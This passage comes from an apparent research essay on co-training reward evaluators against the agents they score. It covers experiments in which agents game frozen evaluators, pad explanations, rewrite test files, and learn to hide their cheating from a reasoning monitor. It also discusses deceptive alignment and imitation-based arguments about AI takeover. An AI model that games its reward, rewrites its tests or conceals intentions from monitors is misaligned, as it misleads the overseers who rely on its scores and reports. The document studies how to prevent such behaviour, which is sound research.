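*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in mathematics. Its evaluator reads the question, the correct answer and the agent's solution, which should make it hard to game. With the evaluator frozen, training went normally until about step 120, when the scores jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy dropped. By the end, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen agent had fallen from 74% to 31% on grade-school problems, and a smaller Llama agent from 38.5% to 24.8% on average over five test sets.

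Hong and colleagues updated their co-trained evaluator on pairs of solutions during the agent's training. The positive example in each pair was a solution by the agent that a rule-based program had accepted as correct. The negative example was the same solution, rewritten by a language model to reach a wrong answer. The program is strict about format and rejects 37% of correct solutions, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. The Llama agent reached 42.7% with the co-trained evaluator and 42.2% when trained on the program's verdicts alone, so most of the benefit over the frozen evaluator could have come from the program.

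The co-trained evaluator was hardly more accurate than the frozen one. On a standard test of judging solutions, the evaluator scored 89.4% before the agent's training and stayed around 89.7% during co-training. An agent that searches for the evaluator's errors needs only one that it can repeat, and a fixed test set may not contain that error. Co-training probably worked because it corrected such errors before the agent learned to exploit them consistently.

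### One repair or continual repair

In both experiments the evaluator changed at every step. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested whether fewer corrections, or ones that took fewer resources, would be enough. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The counselling evaluator had learned from psychologists' preferences and the story evaluator from readers' preferences. They estimated true quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

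Their method, Dynalize, leaves the evaluator frozen and adds penalties to its score. Every five steps a large language model reads 32 of the agent's recent outputs, looks for undesirable habits that the evaluator seems to favour, and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every output for the habits on the current list. The reward is

$$r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) - 0.5 \, n_t(x, y),$$

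where $r(x,y)$ is the frozen evaluator's score and $n_t(x,y)$ is the number of listed habits that the output shows. The method drops a habit from the list when it no longer turns up in the outputs.

| Task and reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Evaluator's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, evaluator alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
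| Stories, evaluator alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

When the agent was trained against the evaluator alone, the evaluator's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. The penalties prevented about three quarters of the fall in counselling and a little over half of it in story writing, and they also raised the peak benchmark score. The gap between counselling replies trained with and without the penalties was about as large when Baldo and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, judge the same replies. They needed a second judge because GLM 5.2 had both written the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, so the agent could have learned to write replies that GLM in particular scores highly.

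The habits were often trivial. When the agent was trained against the evaluator alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the agent's private reasoning, which the evaluator never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

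A penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to prevent habits like these. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit an easy-to-produce feature with hardly any overall drift. For example, if the starting model opens one reply in a hundred with a certain word, an agent that opens every reply with it would lose only 0.005 points of reward at the penalty weight of 0.001 that Chi and colleagues used.

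Perfect accuracy on single replies would not solve this problem either. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and an evaluator that reads one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others begin the same way. An ideal co-trained evaluator would penalise the habit once it was more common in the agent's replies than in the positive examples. When Baldo and colleagues let the evaluator read the agent's earlier replies in the same conversation, the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

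They also tried to fix the counselling evaluator by retraining it on the habits they had found. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies from the earlier training run. In each pair, the winner was a high-scoring reply with none of the listed habits, and the loser showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 examples, trained a new evaluator and started a new agent against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the agent now exploited were new. The evaluator's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

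This is strong evidence against relying on a single repair, at least for this task. The evaluator was retrained on examples of one agent's tricks, but it was then fixed again, and the next agent found different ones. Several rounds of repair work better. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models. In each round, a much larger reward model stood in for human readers and labelled fresh outputs from the latest agent. Gaming decreased from round to round, especially when they trained the evaluator on the combined data from all the rounds. After the third round most versions improved little, and some gaming remained after the fourth.

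So the timing of the repairs matters as well as their number. The agents began gaming the frozen evaluator after roughly 300 steps in GAD and 120 in *Cooper*. An evaluator that changes every step, or every five steps, can respond while a trick is still rare, whereas one that changes only after training ends gives the agent time to start using the trick routinely. The safe interval presumably depends on how fast the agent learns, and none of these experiments measured it.

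### Fixed evaluators that held up

If an evaluator makes no errors, $e$ is zero for every answer, so selecting for a higher score always selects for higher quality. A program that checks exactly what its developers care about is therefore an exception to the premise. Most programs check only something close to it, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the difference matters.

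Arunkumar and colleagues' agent, a language model with 4 billion parameters, receives a request for access to a resource. Each request is described by ten features, such as the user's role, and the agent has to explain why a set of rules allows or blocks it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The exact reward is high when the explanation cites those features and no others. The researchers trained the agent for 150 steps on this reward and, in separate runs, on several flawed versions of it. They scored every run with the exact reward, on which the agent started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

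| Reward used in training | Exact score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
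| Uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

The agents exploited the two rewards that did not penalize citing irrelevant features. An explanation that cites all ten features always cites enough of them, so the agents learned to add irrelevant ones. In one example from late in training, an agent cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the flawed score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell below its starting value.

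The decision-only reward failed for a different reason. The agent nearly always gave the right decision, so almost every explanation scored 1. As a result, GRPO had no score differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading weakened the signal but gave the agent nothing to exploit.

The last two rewards in the table got many scores wrong but did no clear harm. They usually still ranked the better explanation higher, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking. These results are only weak evidence against the premise that an agent can game *any* fixed evaluator, because the test lasted 150 steps, half as long as the agent in GAD needed to start gaming, and the result for the language-model judge comes from a single run.

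Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten further runs with other software and models. Padding lowered the exact score in all ten, clearly in seven, but by 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. In one run, the small model Phi-3.5-mini started with an exact score of 0.672 and lost almost nothing to padding. In another, which differed only in longer initial training, it started at 0.764 and lost 0.087. The more competent agent was therefore easier to corrupt with the same evaluator. This bears on the words "capable enough" in the premise, though it is only one pair of runs.

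The decision-only reward is exact only about the decision and gives no guidance on the reasons. Wang and colleagues make the same point about verifiable rewards for mathematics, which can score a lucky guess with invented reasoning as highly as a real solution. They also warn that an agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them instead of fixing the software.

A small amount of exact checking may greatly reduce an agent's ability to exploit its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator answers questions about a solution, and its answers determine the reward. Late in training, the agent learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

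Freezing an evaluator is sometimes safer than updating it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies environments in which the observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. A reward model that kept training on this reward would learn to value the bonus. Freezing the model before the agent finds the bonus prevents this, and works well if the model has already learned the true reward. On a task where the model hadn't learned the true reward, the agent exploited its errors and performance collapsed. So updating an evaluator helps only if the new training data are better than the evaluator's current judgment.

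### Gaming that the evaluator stops detecting

The successful co-training runs all had a source of such data outside the two models. GAD had GPT-5-Chat's replies, *Cooper* had its rule-based program, and Wolf and colleagues had their larger reward model. Wang and colleagues warn that without such a source, the agent and the evaluator may adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The scores then look stable while the gaming continues undetected by the evaluator. They cite a system whose evaluator often failed to become reliable when it learned only from judgments the system had generated itself.

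Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a second model to monitor an agent's written reasoning on programming tasks. The monitor detected cheating well when its judgments didn't affect the agent's reward. After training against the monitor, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to cheat.

Dynalize could miss gaming of this kind too. It penalises only habits that a language model can recognise in a sample of 32 outputs, and only if they appear in answers to at least two different prompts. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't act before a habit shows in the agent's outputs. It would also never penalise a rare trick, or one that the language model mistakes for good work. To find such tricks, developers would need a measure of quality not used to train either model, such as the human comparisons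 in GAD.

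## What positive examples teach and what they leave open

GAD and RARO had no written definition of a good reply or a good poem. Their evaluators learned the standard from positive examples, and the evaluators in an oversight league would learn human values the same way. If Bricman's first premise is right and nobody writes those values down in time, the evaluators will have to learn them from behaviours or outcomes that people have approved.

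An experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* gives the premise modest support. The agent answered prompts for either an adult or a child, and a language model rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. One version of the agent trained on the plain average of the two ratings, a very simple written definition of a good answer. Another trained against an evaluator that took the same ratings as input, along with the answer's length and topics, and learned how to weigh them from 4,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Both versions started from an agent already fine-tuned on those answers, which beat the original model in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Training on the average lowered this to 73.8%, while training against the evaluator raised it to 85.8%. But when both versions started from the original model, they each reached about 72%. A more careful formula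 might also have beaten the plain average.

### Many standards fit the same examples

Suppose every positive abstract in a collection has the same ten properties. The abstracts are all clear, honest and feasible, but they also all use American spelling, mention preliminary data and so on. An evaluator could require any of the 1,023 combinations of these properties and still accept every positive example. A commenter on Bricman's proposal made the same objection more generally, saying that oversight could settle on many different standards that agree with the initial examples, and that nothing in the argument shows it would settle on the intended one.

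Bricman's answer relies on the negative examples. The agent's attempts become subtler as it improves, and each attempt that the evaluator learns to reject rules out some of the remaining standards. If the agent writes an abstract that is dishonest but has the other nine properties, it satisfies 511 of the combinations, so rejecting it leaves 512. Rejecting ten such abstracts, each lacking a different property, leaves only the combination that requires all ten.

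Unfortunately, that standard requires all ten properties, including the spelling. This kind of co-training labels abstracts by author, so a clear, honest and feasible abstract with British spelling also counts as bad if the agent wrote it. That label rules out the standard the developers had in mind. The only standard that no example can contradict is "this came from the reference source". So with an ideal evaluator and unlimited examples, the process ends when the agent's outputs have the same distribution as the positive examples. But this may not be what anyone intended, and it leaves open how to judge situations unlike any in the examples.

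Bricman conceded much of this, and was unsure whether pressure from the agent would be enough to make the evaluator capture human preferences accurately. Generative adversarial networks seemed to support both sides. Although nobody can define what makes an image realistic, these networks produce images that are much more realistic than random noise, but the images still contain artifacts. Bricman also did not know how the networks compare with models that learn from positive examples alone, a comparison that would help show what negative examples add.

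Another commenter worried that the scheme would produce a capable agent that pursues something easy to measure. What makes a person press a Like button is easy to measure, but what the person wants is much harder, because it depends on how one models the person, and several models can fit the same behaviour. Bricman agreed that not every model would work, and that an evaluator that never interacts with people is at a disadvantage. One possible addition was to let the evaluator ask people for new positive examples. For instance, a single approved abstract written in British English would settle whether the standard allows British spelling.

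The experiments in *Right in the Right Way* suggest that the worry about easy measurement is justified. In one, the agent fixed bugs in Python programs, and the positive examples were human programmers' fixes, which tend to change very little code. When the agent trained on the evaluator's score alone, it learned to make small edits, but its fixes were no more likely to work. The size of an edit is plain from the text, whereas judging whether a fix works requires working out what the program does. Adding unit tests to the reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed small. (RARO did raise accuracy on mathematics without a checker, probably because its evaluator started with some ability to judge correctness.)

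Positive examples are better at conveying habits of style. In the same paper's story-writing experiment, an agent trained only to win a language model's comparisons gave more than half its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding an evaluator trained on human stories brought the agent's tone and style much closer to those of human stories and lowered its win rate only slightly. However, this worked well only when the researchers gave the evaluator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. When given full stories, the evaluator relied heavily on their length, and the agent's stories swung between long and short. The researchers therefore still specified part of the standard themselves when they chose what the descriptions covered.

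An evaluator can also be good at recognising the source of an answer but not much use for choosing between answers from the same source. When the evaluators in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* compared an example answer by GPT-5.1 with an answer by a weaker model, they ranked GPT-5.1's higher about 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The researchers then used them to choose the best of 16 answers by the weaker model. The chosen answers beat a random alternative in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. This gap is probably partly because the 16 answers were often similar. But the features that distinguish two models' answers also may not be the ones that distinguish one model's better answers from its worse ones.

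### When the agent is better than the examples

So far the positive examples have been at least as good as the agent's outputs. In the earlier arithmetic example, the reference answers were right 90% of the time, and an ideal evaluator's signal disappeared when the agent reached the same accuracy. Suppose the agent is now right 99% of the time. A right answer has a log-odds score of $\ln(0.9/0.99) = -0.10$, and a wrong one has $\ln(0.1/0.01) = +2.30$. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.91 that the answer came from the references. The evaluator now rewards wrong answers because they are more likely to be reference answers.

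With groups of 16 answers, about 15% of groups would contain an error. In a group with exactly one error, the wrong answer's score would be almost four standard deviations above the group's average, so GRPO would strongly reinforce it. In the other 85% of groups, every answer would get the same score, so those groups would do nothing to counteract this. Training would therefore push the agent back towards 90%.

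This calculation assumes that the agent got its extra accuracy from outside the game, such as from pretraining or a verifiable reward, because the game alone would have stopped raising accuracy at 90%. It also assumes that the evaluator can recognise wrong answers and has learned how often each source gives them. An evaluator that cannot tell right from wrong would ignore correctness, and one that starts out strongly favouring right answers might take a long time to reverse that preference.

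The agent's errors also have to resemble those in the reference answers to score well. The evaluator scores specific answers to specific questions, so if the reference answers often omit a minus sign, the agent gets a high score for omitting it too, but not for making a different error. Wrong answers still score badly on questions where the reference answers are always correct. The harm occurs on questions with incorrect reference answers, where a more accurate agent would be most useful.

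Errors in reference solutions are a practical problem for strong agents. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI systems on research problems in theoretical physics for which experts had written solutions. The researchers at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they reviewed these problems with the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Nobody was training Astra on these scores, but an evaluator trained on the uncorrected solutions could have penalised its right answers to those problems.

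Real evaluators may reward the faults in positive examples less than the formula predicts. *Right in the Right Way* includes a version of the Countdown task in which the agent can pass by rewriting the test file, and 10% of the positive examples do this. An ideal evaluator would reward cheating whenever the agent cheated less often than the examples did. The reward also included the test result, so cheating earned that part too. Yet the agent's cheating rate rose only briefly, around step 30, then fell and ended at about 1%. Perhaps the evaluator never learned to recognise the cheating examples because they were so few, or the agent cheated too rarely for training to reinforce it. This is encouraging, but an evaluator with more capacity or more training might have come closer to the ideal and rewarded cheating more.

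### Changing what the labels mean

Instructing the evaluator to pick the better answer is not enough if it is still rewarded for picking the reference, as it is in RARO. If the references are right 90% of the time and the agent 99%, exactly one answer is right in about 11% of pairs, and in 92% of those pairs it is the agent's. On these pairs, an evaluator that always picks the right answer earns an average reward of 0.08, one that always picks the wrong answer earns 0.92, and one that always calls a tie earns 0.55. The rewards that Cai and colleagues used would therefore gradually train an evaluator to go against its instructions.

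Asking the evaluator about quality helps if the labels are also about quality, or if the evaluator is a frozen model that can already judge it. A right answer then never scores below a wrong one, whether or not the reference answer is right. But the agent can still game a frozen judge. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a conversational agent on a frozen preference model, WorldPM, first using its raw score and then its estimate of the probability that a reply beats a fixed, highly rated reference. Gaming began after about 4,000 training samples with the reference, compared with about 3,000 without it. If WorldPM estimates the probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, both rewards rank the replies to a given prompt in the same order, so the delay came from the probability leveling off at high scores.

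The choice of reference still matters for these judges. *Writing-RL* (2025) trains language models to write long texts by rewarding the agent when a language model judges its text better than a reference text. The paper reports that weak references, such as texts by the agent's own starting model, soon stopped progress because the agent beat them easily. Very strong references made training unstable early on because the agent rarely beat them. A fixed set of references therefore suits an agent for only part of its training.

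If a program can check answers, developers can use it to improve the positive examples. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, adding its own checked answers isn't enough unless they make up more than nine tenths of the positive examples. If they make up half, the whole set is 95% right, and the agent still gets more reward for errors. It is simpler to run the checker on the references and remove the wrong ones.

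*Right in the Right Way* multiplies the evaluator's score by the checker's verdict, so a wrong answer earns zero reward even if the evaluator classifies it as a reference, as long as the checker is sound. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the references only with the agent's passing outputs, and its score can mainly reflect style.

#### Treating the agent's outputs as unlabelled

The agent's outputs can also stay in the evaluator's training data without being labelled as bad. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argued that an improving agent's outputs are a mixture of successes and failures. Labelling them all as failures eventually forces the evaluator to rely on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting in a camera image. They instead used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and an unsorted mixture.

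Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. If the evaluator calls the whole mixture failures, part of its loss comes from the successes and is undeserved. The references are known successes, so they can be used to estimate that part and subtract it. The evaluator then minimises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\left[-\log D\right] + \max\left(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\log(1-D)\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\left[-\log(1-D)\right]\right).$$

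The first term penalises low scores for the references. The difference inside the second term estimates the loss on the agent's failures alone. The true loss cannot be negative, but a large network that memorises the references can drive the estimate far below zero. The floor at $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is zero or a small positive number, removes any reward for pushing the estimate lower than that.

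If the floor never applies, the ideal evaluator outputs $\eta\,p_+(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, capped at 1. This is the probability that the agent's output is a success, provided the references are typical of all successes. With perfect references and the correct $\eta$, a right answer scores 1 however accurate the agent becomes, whereas under the usual labels its score falls towards one half as the agent improves.

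Xu and Denil tested the method on simulated robots, with an evaluator that received only camera images. In one task, a robot arm had to lift a toy banana. The evaluator in ordinary GAIL overfitted from the start, and the agent never learned the task. With the new loss, the agent came close to the expert and learned faster than with a version of GAIL that randomly altered the images to prevent overfitting. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, it did much better than with that version but fell short of the expert. GAIL's evaluator also became less and less likely to classify expert demonstrations held back from training as successes, while the new evaluator continued to classify them all correctly.

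The method depends on a good value for $\eta$. A value of 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. When $\eta$ was too low, the evaluator classified everything as a failure, and when it was too high, it classified everything as a success. The true share of successes also rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed and left a principled way of choosing it to later work.

For language models, *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the same idea without training a separate evaluator. A small model writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them itself, using one trusted answer as an anchor. The method treats the small model's answers as unlabelled because some may be correct even if they differ from the trusted one.

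Positive-unlabelled learning does not solve the problem in the 99% example, because it assumes that every reference is a success. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that an earlier method of this kind fails with imperfect references, since the agent still imitates all of them equally. In the paper's own method, the references are treated as the unsorted mixture and the agent imitates them selectively. This should help when the references least like the agent's current behaviour are the best ones, but for an agent at 99%, those references are the wrong ones.

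The table compares ideal evaluators for the agent at 99%. "Checked" means a program has removed the wrong references, and the unlabelled rows use the true $\eta$ of 0.99.

| Training of the evaluator | Reward, right answer | Reward, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| References against agent | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Half the positives are checked agent answers | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Checked references against agent | 0.50 | 0 |
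| Agent's answers unlabelled | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agent's answers unlabelled, references checked | 1.00 | 0 |
| References against passing agent answers, multiplied by the checker's verdict | 0.47 | 0 |

Wrong answers score worse than correct ones only in the rows that use a checker thoroughly. A grant abstract has no such checker, so someone would have to judge which references and drafts are good, which is the work that labelling by author was meant to avoid.

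Developers could instead stop training at parity, when the evaluator can no longer distinguish the agent's outputs from references it has not seen. They would avoid rewarding errors but give up any improvement beyond the references. There may also be no single stopping point. An agent might be more accurate than its references while its explanations are still clumsier, and further training to improve the explanations could make it less accurate.

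### Meeting the agent halfway

Christiano's proposal on Arbital addresses another mismatch: sometimes the agent can do the task but can't do it the way the demonstrator does. In the proposal, Hugh the demonstrator and Arthur the agent each try to convince Eva the evaluator that they are the other.

In his companion post, Christiano explains the benefit with a video game. Suppose Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star that Arthur, the agent, cannot learn to reach. Eva may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's human". Arthur then spends his training chasing stars and may score very few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's total by other means. When Hugh discovers Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars and tries to score well without them. Eva then has to look for another difference, and Arthur gets demonstrations he can follow. If Eva is a simple weighted sum, Hugh may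 be able to read the rule from the weights. Otherwise he has to find it by experiment, or Eva has to be able to explain her judgements.

Christiano calls what Arthur can learn this way the intersection of the two players' abilities. Eva's rule divides the successful ways of doing a task into those that look like Hugh's and those that look like Arthur's. Training gets stuck if Arthur can't find any way on Hugh's side and Hugh can't find any on Arthur's. The intersection can do the task if Eva can't learn a rule that causes this. It can be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can't move at all.

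This is also why imitation is limited. Suppose Arthur can reach a star that Hugh can't. Eva learns to identify Arthur by his collecting it, so Arthur learns to leave it alone. Hugh can give up a skill that Arthur lacks, but he can't acquire one of Arthur's skills just by trying to look like him.

Christiano thinks that demonstrators could get past this limit by using AI systems. Suppose Hugh asks three copies of an agent that is right 90% of the time and demonstrates the majority answer. If the copies make errors independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A new agent that matches these demonstrations has the same accuracy, and a majority of three copies of that agent is right 99.8% of the time if their errors are also independent. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, and if they always do, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Better ways of using assistants, such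 as dividing a problem into parts or having one copy check another's work, depend on similar assumptions. Christiano suspected that the approach could make full use of whatever abilities AI systems have, but called this a big open question.

These demonstrations take a lot of effort, so Christiano would not require one for every decision. At random moments, the system would pause before acting and call in Hugh. Without seeing Arthur's choice, Hugh would study the situation, consult Eva and any AI assistants, and choose his own action. Eva would then try to guess which of the two actions was Hugh's. If Arthur can't predict when this will happen, he has to choose every action as if Eva were about to compare it with Hugh's.

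### Is an imitator safe?

Christiano saw a safety advantage in this arrangement. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, never for changing the world, and Hugh would be very unlikely to act catastrophically. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can attribute it to Arthur, and developers can block any action she rates as probably his.

The argument also applies to imitation more generally. Cohen and Hutter (2025) note in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Better training makes the imitation more accurate, so it should make that failure less likely.

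Cohen and Hutter attribute one objection to the AI researcher David Krueger. It resembles the problem of many standards. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description of what people do than "achieve this goal as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler description, and the best way to achieve a goal might involve taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world. A system capable of doing that should be able to tell the difference, and training would favour the description that fits all the data. Their reply is convincing for everyday human conduct, which the data cover well, but less so for situations that no human has faced.

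A more serious reply is that an agent could imitate people well during training without having aims like theirs. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. A planning process inside the agent might have its own goal and recognise that it is in training. It would then imitate people to keep training from altering it, and pursue its own goal after deployment. Eva could not detect this from Arthur's outputs, because until deployment they would be just like Hugh's.

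Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt it. First, a process that exists only to help predict human actions doesn't need to believe that it is part of a lasting world outside the computation, or that its choices now will affect what it can do later. Second, during training it would only approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually put that process's parameters to better use. They admit that the second argument is not decisive and gets more complicated in networks that use the same parameters for several purposes.

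Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may not carry over to schemes in which an evaluator trains the agent, because it concerns supervised learning from recorded human actions. They consider long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning far more dangerous, and they criticise people who apply arguments about one kind of algorithm to another. Arthur's target is human conduct, but he learns it through reinforcement learning on Eva's score. If he does something that Eva mistakes for human conduct, training reinforces it. The argument for his safety therefore also depends on how hard Eva is to fool.

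Even a perfect imitation is only as safe as the person it imitates. A comment in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people, and so imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Running an imitation thousands of times faster than a person, or giving it control of a company, would put it in such circumstances.

An oversight league would also give up part of this protection on purpose, since Bricman wants the agent to become much more capable than any person. As long as the agent only has to match people, the evaluator can treat any conduct unlike a human's as suspect. If the agent is to surpass them, the evaluator has to accept some plans that no human would have produced, and it needs another way to distinguish good plans from dangerous ones.

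## Where negative examples come from and which to keep

Negative examples can help with this, because they can include bad plans that no human would have written. Most of the schemes so far used the agent's latest outputs. Developers can also reuse outputs from earlier versions of the agent, train a separate model to find high-scoring nonsense, or damage good outputs on purpose. Each source covers different mistakes, and developers can be much surer with some sources than with others that the examples are bad.

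### The league's training signals

Each of the five training signals in Bricman's oversight league corresponds to a different source of negative examples. Planted errors are a sixth source that the proposal does not include.

| Source of negative examples | The league's name for it | Earlier model | Tried with language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current agent | Present exploitation | AlphaStar's main exploiters | Yes |
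| Past versions of the agent | Past exploitation | AlphaStar's league exploiters | Yes |
| Simulated future versions | Future exploitation | Unrolled adversarial networks | Not as proposed |
| Inputs changed slightly to cause an error | Adversarial robustness | Image classifiers | Yes |
| Inputs changed freely to raise the score | Contrastive dreaming | DeepDream | In modified forms |
| Good work with a planted error | None | None | Yes |

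AlphaStar's league contained main agents, which DeepMind trained to win at StarCraft, and exploiters, which it trained only to find weaknesses in other players. Main exploiters played the current main agents, and league exploiters played all past players. In the oversight league, the agent and the evaluator look for each other's weaknesses themselves, without separate exploiters. The evaluator learns the agent's recent tricks from the current version of the agent and its recurring tricks from a mixture of past versions. Bricman would also train the agent against past evaluators so that it does not forget their weaknesses. Training the agent this way is largely untried, and it seems risky because it would preserve the agent's skill at gaming evaluators.

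Future exploitation is meant to steer the evaluator away from updates that the agent could soon counter. Unrolled adversarial networks apply a similar idea to the other player, the image generator, which takes into account how its opponent would respond over the next few steps. In the league, the evaluator would look ahead instead, and developers would compute its gradient through several simulated updates of the agent. This is hard with language models because text consists of discrete words, so no exact gradient passes through it, and because looking five steps ahead would take five simulated agent updates for every evaluator update. Nobody appears to have tried it. A substitute that needs less compute would be to train a copy of the agent against the current evaluator for a while and use the copy's outputs as negative examples before the real agent discovers the same tricks.

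Adversarial robustness and contrastive dreaming are extra training for the evaluator alone, intended to keep it ahead of the agent. In adversarial robustness training, developers look for tiny changes to an input that cause the largest possible error. In contrastive dreaming, they allow large changes, search for the input with the highest score, and label it as bad. Contrastive dreaming is based on DeepDream, a technique that can alter a photograph until an image classifier rates it as extremely dog-like, though it looks like no real dog. Likewise, the grant abstract with the highest possible score might be a string of fashionable phrases.

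### Why the evaluator needs old examples

Suppose a grant-writing agent has three tricks: promising too many results, piling up jargon, and claiming partnerships that do not exist. If the evaluator trains only on the latest abstracts, the agent can cycle through the tricks, reusing each one once it has dropped out of the evaluator's training data. Christiano described this loop when comparing his own proposal with apprenticeship learning, and pointed out that the evaluator could lose every round.

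Even an ideal evaluator can cause this. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with correct answers, answers that contain an invented fact, and refusals. The table adds illustrative numbers. The agent used to invent facts, but after a large update it mostly refuses.

| Kind of answer | References | Agent before | Agent now | Score, current negatives | Score, half the negatives from before |
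|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Invented fact | 10% | 69% | 1% | 2.30 | −1.25 |
| Refusal | 10% | 1% | 69% | −1.93 | −1.25 |

The scores are log density ratios, as before. When all the negatives come from the current agent, invented facts score highest, because the agent now produces them less often than the references do. The next update would therefore push the agent back towards inventing facts. When half the negatives come from the earlier version, correct answers score highest.

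The usual remedy is to train against all past strategies instead of only the last one, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and RARO both do. In a version of this idea that game theorists call fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behaviour then approaches an equilibrium. If the evaluator could check for only one of the three tricks at a time, choosing at random would catch the agent a third of the time, whichever trick it used. But a neural network can learn to penalise all three at once, as long as its training data keep including them.

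The update rule can cause cycling too. In a very simple game, one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. But if both players take ordinary gradient steps of size $\eta$, their squared distance from that point grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step, so they circle outwards. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use an update that also takes the previous gradient into account:

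$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\left(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\right).$$

Here $z$ contains both players' parameters, and $F$ gives the direction that each player should move away from. With small steps, this rule makes the players of the simple game spiral inwards. Juneja and colleagues combine it with negative examples from past versions of the model that writes them. They prove convergence for a simplified form of their game but do not claim that training real networks finds the equilibrium.

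### Half the batch from the past

Ma and colleagues tested stored negatives on GAD, the method that trains an agent to imitate GPT-5-Chat. They stored past comparisons and drew half of every evaluator batch from them. Each comparison contained a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's reply and an old reply by the agent. The old comparisons replaced fresh ones, so the evaluator trained on no more examples than in ordinary GAD. The agent still learned only from its own fresh replies.

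They explain the effect with two kinds of reply. GPT-5-Chat writes kind A 80% of the time and kind B 20% of the time, while the agent currently does the reverse. If all the negatives are current, an ideal evaluator scores A above B by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

Now suppose that the stored replies are evenly split between A and B. With half the negatives from the store, A makes up 35% of them and B makes up 65%, so the gap falls to

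$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01.$$

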